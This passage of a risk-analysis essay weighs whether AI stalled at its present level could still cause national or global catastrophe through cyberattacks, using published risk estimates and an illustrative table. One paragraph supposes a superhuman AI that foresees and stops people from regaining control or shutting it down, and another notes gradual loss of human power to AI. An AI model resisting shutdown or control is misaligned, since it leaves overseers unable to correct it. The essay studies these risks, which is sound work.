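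Whether a cyberattack would refute the claim about all catastrophes depends on how bad a catastrophe has to be. If any severe event counts, a single AI-assisted attack as costly as NotPetya would be enough. Someone who means a national catastrophe could accept that such attacks will happen and still think a plateau prevents catastrophe. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that military hacking agents are a credible path to catastrophe. The paper borrows a definition that puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. That tsunami killed about 230,000 people, far more than a national catastrophe requires but far fewer than a global one.

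The case for calling present AI dangerous enough doesn't depend on extinction. An attack that kills thousands of people is a disaster even if civilisation survives, and a small annual risk adds up over a long plateau. If present AI added one percentage point to the annual chance of a national catastrophe, the chance of at least one extra catastrophe in 30 years would be about 26 percent. Defenders would probably reduce the annual risk over time, but nobody could take back the open-weight models that attackers already have.

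A very large disaster could also make other dangers harder to handle. Denkenberger and colleagues call the loss of industry an "existential risk factor" because it would weaken humanity's ability to cooperate against threats that could cause extinction.

Those who worry mainly about more advanced AI can reply that people recover from cyberattacks. Even a global catastrophe need not be permanent. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years, and civilisation continued. Denkenberger and colleagues think even a worldwide loss of industry would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they give reasons why civilisation might not recover, such as a lack of easily accessible fossil fuels, a less stable climate or the permanent loss of technical knowledge. These obstacles are possible but speculative, and a cyberattack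 would leave most factories and books intact and most engineers alive.

Losing control of a superhuman AI could be much harder to recover from than a cyberattack, because the AI might prevent people from regaining control. A power company can disconnect a hacked computer, but a system far more capable than its operators might foresee this and stop them. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity, the worst result of a cyberattack on power grids, as a last resort to stop a rogue AI.

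A plateau should therefore remove much more existential risk than ordinary catastrophic risk, though some existential risk would remain. Denkenberger and colleagues give two sets of guesses about a global loss of industry from any cause. The first, based on a poll at a 2018 conference, is an average chance of 0.3 percent a year and a 16 percent loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happens. The second, from Anders Sandberg, is 0.09 percent and 7 percent. Multiplying each pair gives an expected yearly loss of about one part in 2,000 of that potential for the first set and one in 16,000 for the second. Most of this risk may come from solar storms, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The researchers knew of no estimate for a global cyberattack, and AI would account for only part of the risk from one.

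Existing AI might also pose an existential risk that has nothing to do with cyberattacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a severe disruption doesn't automatically become a global catastrophe, and that people could gradually and permanently lose power to AI without any initial disaster. During a plateau, companies and governments could keep handing decisions to the models they already have. We can't judge how dangerous that would be from evidence about hacking.

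### Does a risk that existed before AI count as AI risk?

Hackers could cause blackouts and governments could misread intrusions long before AI was useful to attackers. Some people therefore object that such a catastrophe shouldn't count as an AI catastrophe, even if the attackers used a model.

AI may still account for part of the risk, though the objection is right that we shouldn't blame it for all of it. We hold smoking responsible for the extra cases of lung cancer among smokers, even though people who have never smoked also get the disease. Similarly, AI's share of the risk is the difference between the chance of a catastrophe with AI and the chance without it. The table gives an example with invented figures.

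| World | Chance of a national catastrophe each year |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5% |
| AI stalled at its December 2026 level | 1.5% |
| AI keeps improving | 3% |

Here, AI that keeps improving adds 2.5 percentage points to the annual risk. A plateau prevents 1.5 points of that increase and leaves 1 point. Someone who claims that a plateau removes the risk from AI has to argue that the first two rows should be about the same. Their order could even reverse if AI helped defenders more than attackers.

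The difference probably varies a lot between kinds of attack. It could be large for worms, because AI has helped most with writing the exploits they need. It could be close to zero for a worldwide blackout or an accidental nuclear war, because the states most able to cause one didn't need AI's help. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims about global catastrophe than against claims about severe events.

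The difference also affects what to do. In the example, even perfect restrictions on AI could remove only one percentage point of the 1.5 percent risk that remains in a plateau. Spare transformers, hand-operated pumps and plans for sharing food would reduce the damage from any long blackout, including one caused by a solar storm.
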